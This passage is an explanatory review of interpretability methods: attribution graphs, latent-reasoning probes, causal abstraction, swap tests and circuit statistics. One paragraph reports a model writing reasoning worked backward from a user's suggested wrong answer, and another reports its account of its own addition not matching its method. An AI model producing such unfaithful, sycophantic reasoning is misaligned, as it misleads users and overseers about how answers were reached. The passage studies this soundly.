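For simplicity, we can set the threshold to zero. If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs intermediate features that each recognize certain pairs, which later features can combine into a sum. The real model must have some such step too, as the substitute does, because its MLP neurons also add up their inputs.

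When the researchers suppressed the features for the estimate, the last-digit route still worked as before, and suppressing the last-digit features left most of the estimate intact. The answers changed in a partly predictable way. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 plus 9. Similarly, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The label "near 92" is also only approximate, because 88 ends in 8 too and is closer to 92 than 98 is. The researchers attribute the 9 in 98 to other signals about the size of the sum.

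The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the model predicted the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the label than another worked sum, because the feature had the expected effect in a context that nobody had in mind when naming it.

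The model's own account of carrying the 1 is therefore only partly right. The last digit does come from 6 plus 9, but the tens digit comes from the estimate. The same features as before appeared in the graph for the conversation where the model gave that account. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

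Researchers can also use graphs to test the steps a model writes before its answer. In one example, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, and then multiply the result by 5. The prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new one. In a similar problem that required only the square root of 64, the model ended with the correct answer whatever the user suggested. But they chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find, which is easier than searching for unfaithful reasoning without already suspecting where it occurs.

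### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show only that the model sometimes takes readable intermediate steps.

When a graph does work, a trained person can often see the main routes within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two. Tests on the model can take longer. Although this is quick for a research project, it is slow for checking a system that answers thousands of questions a day.

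The largest gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. They treat attention weights as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with the word "Aunt", the graph explains the next word, "Sally", by pointing to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out that the earlier "Sally" came after "Aunt", which is why the prediction works. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Further investigation found three features that seem to respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention to these graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation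 Through Feature Interactions*, so this is a limit of the original method more than of attribution graphs in general.

A graph of active features also leaves out inactive features that help explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and familiar names switch them off. The model says that Michael Jordan played basketball partly because these features are off. Researchers can add nodes for inactive features if they already suspect which ones matter.

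Error terms represent the parts of the original model's computation that the substitute does not reproduce. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. In one case, the model refused a malware request whose words had been scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

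Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A node labeled "say 'during'" therefore represents a feature that handles only some of the cases where the model outputs that word, and a different set of features may do the same job in another graph.

### Steps that the substitute can skip

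A cross-layer transcoder can also use fewer steps than the model it imitates. Suppose the model recognizes Copenhagen in one layer and uses that in the next layer to produce "Denmark". The transcoder can reproduce this with two features in sequence, or with a single early feature that writes directly to both layers if the early layer has enough information to predict the later layer's output.

The training penalty favors the single feature. For each active feature, Ameisen and colleagues charge

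tanh(c × length of everything the feature writes × activation)

where c is a constant, tanh is the squeezing function from Neural Programmer, and a further constant scales the whole penalty. With c and the activations set to 1, two features that each write a vector of length 1 cost 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. One feature that writes both vectors has a combined length of √2 and costs tanh(1.41), or 0.89. If both versions imitate the model equally well, training prefers the cheaper one, and the graph shows one step where the model took two.

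One prompt paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for the partner of Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. With the cross-layer transcoder, the Copenhagen features collapsed into the first layer and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. On a capital-city analogy, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

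The shorter graph is easier to read, and many of the extra steps in the longer one only repeat a feature. The shorter graph can also trace more of the influence on the output back to the prompt (61% in one comparison, against 37% with separate transcoders). The rest of the influence began at error terms. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the real model contains the back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, their graph is unfaithful there. A step's absence from such a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it, while a step that appears, like Texas, is better supported, especially if swapping it changes the answer as expected.

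They also tested many pairs of features by removing the earlier feature from the model. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Making the same changes to the patched substitute and the real model had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed much more after further layers. The graphs are more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains, which is a drawback because readers mostly want to follow the whole chain.

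Other groups can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces them for popular models with public weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the same construction to replicate the tracing of a simple mechanism. In a larger collaboration, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the work. These efforts made the method available to more people, but they are only partly independent, since some of the people who invented it took part. A replication with the same kind of transcoder would also share any tendency to skip steps, so agreement between two such graphs would not rule out skipped steps.

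### Reasoning without words

When a language model writes out its reasoning, it turns its final vector into a token at each position and then reads that token back in. Coconut, a training method from 2024, leaves out the token. At a few reserved positions, the model receives its own last vector directly:

input at position k = final-layer vector at position k − 1

After these positions, the model writes its answer in ordinary words. Training scores only the visible text, so it doesn't specify what the vectors should contain. CODI, from 2025, trains a model to compress written reasoning into a short series of vectors. Both methods save time by replacing a long text with a few vectors, but this removes the text that a person could have read.

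In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the steps. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights and used six vectors per problem. On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, Qwen3-8B answered 50.4% correctly when trained with Coconut and 62.1% when trained with CODI.

The researchers read the vectors with probes, simple procedures that try to extract a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. In an invented problem, someone has three boxes of four pencils and gives away five. The written steps are 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 5 = 7. The researchers ran the model on written steps like these and saved its internal vector at the end of each step. They also averaged the wordless vectors that roughly corresponded to each step. A probe then had to produce the saved vector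 from the averaged one.

One probe was a linear map, a single matrix trained on data from 1,000 problems. It turned the wordless vectors to point in nearly the same directions as the saved ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.61 higher than without the map. Another probe, which needed no training, passed the averaged vector through the part of the model that normally chooses the next token. The top choice matched the written step 38% of the time, whereas random guesses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would almost never match.

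The 38% is good evidence that the vectors contain something about the steps. The linear map is harder to judge. For the larger models, the matrix has about 17 million adjustable numbers, enough to fit a few thousand examples almost perfectly even if there is no real relationship to find, and Chang and colleagues do not mention holding back any problems for testing. If vectors from the ends of written steps are similar whatever the steps say, a map could also score well by always producing the average vector. Comparing the map with no map doesn't rule out either possibility. A better comparison would be to pair each problem's vectors with the steps of a different problem and measure how far the score falls.

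A third analysis has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues trained a small network to assign a lower "energy" to each successive vector between the question and the answer, and in 99.0% of cases the energy fell at every step. They take this as a sign of an orderly descent toward the solution, but the network could succeed by detecting each vector's position in the sequence, whether or not later vectors are closer to solving the problem.

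### Whether the model uses a step that a probe can read

Even a perfect probe would show only that the vectors contain the information. The model computes them after reading the question, so the number 12 might be easy to read from them simply because the question mentions three boxes of four pencils. The model could calculate the answer another way, with no later step depending on the vector that contains the 12.

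Chang and colleagues therefore changed the vectors and recorded how often the answer changed. The last column below gives their average changes in log probability as factors, so × 0.86 means the probability of the target answer typically fell by 14%.

| Change | Answers that changed | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six vectors | 10.7% | × 0.86 |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% | × 0.89 |
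| Turn an early vector toward one from a similar solved problem | 21.5% | × 2.3 |
| Push an early vector toward the correct answer | 24.1% | × 2.8 |
| Swap in the vectors from another problem | 2.5% | × 0.95 |
| Swap in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | × 0.01 |

Their results count against their conclusion that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning and that the early ones are critical. When all six vectors were removed, about nine in ten answers stayed the same, so the model didn't need the vectors to reach its answer on most problems. Keeping the first vector saved only two percentage points, a small effect given that they call the early vectors a "causal hub".

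The most informative result comes from swapping the vectors between problems, which changed 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing the vectors did. If the vectors held the steps 12 and 7, replacing them with vectors from an unrelated problem should change many answers. One explanation is that the model mostly ignores the problem-specific information in the vectors and works better when those positions contain something of the usual kind.

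Chang and colleagues consider the swap a success because the answer shifted toward the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If the 48.3% counts how often the other answer became more likely, it is about what chance would produce. The comparison with written reasoning somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since written reasoning often includes the final number and the model only has to copy it, but the gap between 95.0% and 2.5% is still very large.

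The two edits that changed more than a fifth of the answers show that the vectors can influence the output, but not that they do so by holding steps. The second of these edits makes whichever small change to the vector would most increase the probability of the correct answer. Such an edit will move the output whenever the output is at all sensitive to the vector, whatever the vector normally contains.

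The researchers also used edits based on their probes and measurements to improve the models. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in all 120 combinations of edit, model, training method and question set. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be luck, though the combinations share models and questions. But the gains are small, and nudging a vector toward more typical values could help even if the vector doesn't store a step. As described, the edit that pushes toward the correct answer also requires knowing that answer, which someone using the model would not.

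A test like the one that turned Texas into California is missing. In the pencil problem, a researcher would change the vector so that the probe reads 20 instead of 12, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the model answers 15. If it did, the decoded 12 would be a step toward the answer. If it still answered 7, the probe would have found a number that the model had available but did not use. The linear map could help construct the changed vector, since it already connects the vectors to the steps.

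## Whether the network carries out the program shown

Suppose a transformer adds three numbers, and a researcher recovers the program "add a and b, then add c", which gives the same answer as the network on every input. The program "add b and c, then add a" also gives the same answers, because (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). The two programs differ only in their intermediate value, so comparing outputs cannot show which of them the network follows, if it follows either.

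A spurious program gives wrong answers when the table changes, but both programs here are correct on every input, so the researcher has to look inside the network to choose between them.

### Swapping a value between two runs

One way to look inside is to move part of the network's state from one run to another. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 7) and saves the part that might hold the intermediate value. Then the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is normally 6, and overwrites the same part with the saved one. The new output depends on what that part holds:

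| What the part holds | Value from (4, 5, 7) | Still from (1, 2, 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 | c = 3 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | a = 1 | 13 |
| a + c | 11 | b = 2 | 13 |
| the whole sum | 16 | nothing | 16 |
| nothing that affects the answer | – | a, b and c | 6 |

An output of 12 supports a + b and counts against the other four possibilities. An output of 13 counts against a + b but leaves two candidates. Taking the saved state from (4, 6, 8) instead would distinguish those two, because the outputs would be 13 for a + b, 15 for b + c and 14 for a + c.

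Researchers therefore make many swaps and report how often the network's output matches the program's output after the same swap. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. If the network carries out the program, a swap should produce a particular wrong answer, as in the test that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento".

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a definition on this idea. It requires a translation from the network's states to the program's values. A researcher can change the network's state, let the network run and translate the result. Or the researcher can translate the change, make it in the program and run the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same place:

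translation of (network run with the change) = program run with the translated change

One of their examples is a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural program checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results.

In one small example network, the first pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂, feeds two neurons with the values max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the inputs are equal, both neurons are 0; otherwise, one is positive. So the translation can map equal neuron values to "the first pair matches". Four neurons in the next layer have no counterpart in the program, which is acceptable because an abstraction leaves out detail.

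Trained networks rarely keep each of a program's values in its own group of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the task and could not find separate groups for the two checks. They first had to rotate the space of neuron values so that each of the program's values corresponded to a weighted mixture of neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts. The translation between program and network is therefore trained to make the program fit, and a translation that is too flexible can make almost any program fit.

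### Four checks on every step

Swap accuracy depends only on outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that researchers should also compare the intermediate values directly. They divide the network and the program into the same number of steps and use translations in both directions. One reads a program value from the network's state, and the other writes a program value back as a network state. They then propose four axioms, or requirements, for each step:

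| Axiom | Procedure | What should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the program from the start to this step | The program's value and the value read from the network |
| Component equivalence | Read the network's state before this step and run only this step of the program | The program's value and the value read from the network after the step |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the program up to this step, write its value into the network and let the network finish | The new output and the network's usual output |
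| Component replaceability | Let the program do only this step and the network do the rest | The new output and the network's usual output |

If the network carries out the program "add a and b, then add c" on the input (1, 2, 3), the value read after the first step should be 3, with c not yet added. Writing that value back into the network should leave the answer at 6.

The axioms don't have to hold on every input. Each has an error rate, which a researcher can estimate by counting failures on test inputs. The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps fails on 5% of inputs, and no two steps fail on the same input, then every input has a step that fails, even though each step looks fairly good by itself.

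Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to classify logical formulas by whether they can be true. Each formula has up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and can be true if some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

The recovered program works by brute force. The first layer gathers the two terms of each clause. The second layer tests the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true and false, using 34 neurons that each respond to certain assignments. If any of these neurons is active, the model answers that the formula is satisfiable.

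The part about the neurons has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to make a neuron less active.

| Error rate | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Program and network disagree about the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output changes when the program replaces the network up to this point | 0.3% | 1.3% |

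The simple version reproduces the outputs better but describes the neurons less accurately, so someone who compared only outputs would have chosen the worse explanation. The disagreement rates look high partly because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If errors in different neurons were independent, the rates would be about 1.1% and 0.6% per neuron.

The first layer shows the opposite pattern. Ignoring the order of the two terms, the clauses read from the network matched the program's on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas. But writing the clauses back into the network changed 4.2% of its answers, so the original state must have contained something else that sometimes affected the answer.

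The low output error rates also depend on how the researchers put the program's values back into the network. They counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when writing them back. Without this boost, 13.5% of answers changed with the simple version and 24.9% with the detailed one. The program may correctly identify which neurons are active, but the network's answers also depend on how active they are.

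A second case study examined a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and others had concluded in 2023 that the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. Palumbo and colleagues found no violations of their axioms, but only when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for the second step was 100%. Comparing states by their effects makes sense if the other differences are irrelevant to the answer, but it weakens the two equivalence axioms, which were meant to check more than effects. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

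### Statistical tests of circuits

Researchers studying language models often start by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's connections that they believe performs a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for such claims.

To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to supply values for the connections outside it. They usually take these from a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information. In one task, GPT-2 reads a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to a year beginning with "19", and should continue with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that constraint but leaves the sentence almost the same.

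They propose three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, with each ahead on 40% to 60% of examples.
- **Independence:** when the circuit is disabled, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

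They applied these tests to two circuits built from known RASP programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both circuits built from RASP programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Predicting a variable name in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
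| Choosing the person who receives something | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2, and the other two trained circuits come from much smaller transformers. Failing the equivalence test does not imply a large difference, because a circuit that always scored very slightly below the full model would also fail. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test detected no clear difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

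The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. About half the connections in the circuit for later years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for recipients, could be removed without much effect on how well the circuit matched the model. An explanation based on these circuits would therefore include many unnecessary connections.

More lenient tests compared the circuits with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Disabling any of the four trained circuits also did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So the proposed circuits included important parts of the model, even if their boundaries were not exact.

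However, the amount of damage is a poor guide to those boundaries. For both GPT-2 circuits, disabling the entire model did less damage than disabling the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues found this when they filled the disabled connections with values from the altered prompt, but not when they used zeros.

A circuit that passed every test would still show only where the computation happens, because the same connections could compute a + b or b + c.

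### When several programs pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Reading each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

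An invented neuron shows how one set of numbers can have more than one reading:

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Count as 1 if above 0.3 | Count as 1 if above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold the neuron computes OR, and with the higher one it computes AND. The values themselves don't favor either threshold.

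Swapping values did not show which program the network carries out. Méloux and colleagues wrote two different programs for XOR and searched the network for places where each program's intermediate values might be. They found 159 placements with perfect swap accuracy, including some for both programs. Many placements put the same program in different neurons, so there is less disagreement than the count suggests, but the results still support two different accounts of the procedure the network uses.

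As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one gate reading.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the problem, because a network that needs most of its neurons has less room for alternatives. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, but the researchers could not check whether they do.

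All of these networks are tiny or do very simple tasks, and language models might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales.

The addition example shows how two programs can both pass a swap test. Suppose one layer simply stores a, b and c separately, and the next layer adds all three at once. The network never computes a + b or b + c as a separate step. A researcher can nevertheless describe the stored state in either of these ways:

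| Translation | State for (1, 2, 3) | After the swap from (4, 5, 7) | Translated back to (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b, b, c) | (3, 2, 3) | (9, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 3) | 12 |
| (a, b + c, c) | (1, 5, 3) | (1, 12, 3) | (1, 9, 3) | 13 |

For every pair of inputs, the first translation would give exactly the output that "add a and b, then add c" predicts, and the second would give exactly the output that the rival program predicts. A researcher can therefore identify the intermediate value from an output of 12 or 13 only if they already know which part of the state to swap.

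### When the translation does the work

These two translations use only addition and subtraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, every program for a task passes the swap test on every network that solves the task, under a few conditions. Each layer must preserve all information about the input and be able to lead to every output, the possible inputs must be ones that can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and the network must have room for the program's steps.

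The proof works because a translation can act as a giant lookup table. Each input produces a different state in the layer, so the table can map each state to the values the program would have for that input. After a swap, it can map the new values to a network state that produces the output the program predicts. The table then contains the program, and the network itself might work completely differently.

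Sutter and colleagues tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. In one experiment, they knew the right answer because they had trained networks to use a particular formula. Let p, q and r each say whether a pair of inputs matches. Two formulas always agree:

(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

Researchers trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second, then measured the swap accuracy of both formulas on each network. A linear translation can only form weighted mixtures of neurons, while the nonlinear translation was a ten-layer neural network. A network that ignored the swaps would have scored about 50%.

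| Formula the network learned | Linear, correct formula | Linear, rival formula | Nonlinear, rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| q and (p or r) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear translation favored the correct formula in both networks. The nonlinear translation made the rival formula look just as good, so a researcher who relied on it could not have told which formula the network had learned.

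The same thing happened with untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues looked for a simple program in Pythia, a family of language models. The program identifies who receives something in a sentence about two people by checking which one is giving and naming the other. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned this task. But a nonlinear translation reached almost perfect swap accuracy on all four before training, when their weights were still random. The ability to do the task must have come from the translation. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes a network that solves the task.

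In practice, some programs were hard to fit. On the task with two pairs of objects, one program copied the first object and then calculated the answer in a single step. Its swap accuracy stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation was too small to fit this program. In their reply, Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such translations, but that difficulty seems to apply mainly to this program, because the nonlinear translation fitted most of the others well.

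### Restricting the translation

The most common reply is to allow only linear translations, which assumes that networks store the relevant values as weighted mixtures of neurons. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a value nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do. This is reasonable support for the assumption, but most researchers look for these values with linear methods, which would miss exceptions.

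Linear translations did well in the experiment with the two formulas. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear translation may contribute something of its own. The translations in the addition example are also linear, and they make both programs fit. Requiring translations to be linear therefore makes false matches less likely but doesn't rule them out.

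Designers can also fix the translation before training. In Neural Programmer, the first number in the list of selected rows always refers to the first row, so the researcher has no translation to choose. Sutter and colleagues similarly trained their two networks to keep each formula's values in assigned neurons. This requires control over the training, which most people who want to explain a language model don't have.

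The axioms also need restrictions, because the researcher chooses how to read values from the network and write them back, and a complex method could do some of the program's computation itself. In the study of logical formulas, reading a neuron meant checking whether its value was above 0.5, which is too simple to do much of that computation.

### Preferring the shorter program

If several programs pass, a researcher might choose the shortest, on the assumption that training tends to produce short procedures. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks learn and generalize in ways that favor compression. A short program is also easier to use for predictions.

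A trained model can follow a longer procedure than necessary. The Copy circuit copied every element twice, and choosing the shortest program would have hidden that. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would be right to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node. Length also can't be used to choose between (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), because they are equally long.

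### Testing on new inputs

A translation that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that are not in the table. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the Pythia model of 410 million weights, training the translation on one set of names and evaluating it on another. On the model with random weights, the nonlinear translation now failed, which shows that its earlier match came from memorizing names. On the trained model, the nonlinear translation was still perfect and the linear one was fairly accurate.

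The test assumes that the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters. In the experiment with the two formulas, the researchers also evaluated the translations on new inputs, but they drew these numbers at random in the same way as before, and the rival formula still passed.

Geiger and colleagues consider prediction on unfamiliar inputs central to a good explanation. Suppose a child can do the two-pair task when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child makes two comparisons and then compares the results, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the proposed program was too general, even if it described the original answers perfectly. For networks, Geiger and colleagues expect a program to carry over to unfamiliar inputs only if the translation uses values the network itself works with.

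Testing new inputs would not help with the network that stores a, b and c, because both of its translations work for any numbers.

### Accepting several descriptions

The remaining reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. The two formulations rely on different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists choose whichever is more convenient.

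Some explanations differ only in their level of detail, which is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. At the most detailed level, the circuit is its own interpretation, which is perfectly accurate but doesn't help a reader. In the task with two pairs, "check each pair, then compare" and a full description of the neurons can both be true.

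The two programs for adding three numbers are at the same level of detail, so this doesn't reconcile them. Accepting both assumes that the reader mainly wants to predict or control the output. Either program is good enough for that, because each comes with a translation showing how to change the state and what the network will then answer. Geiger and colleagues similarly accept a permissive definition of carrying out a program, but add that many programs that meet it will explain very little. A reader who wants to know which two numbers the network added first needs more than control over its answers. For the network that stores a, b and c and adds them all at once, both programs give that reader a wrong answer.
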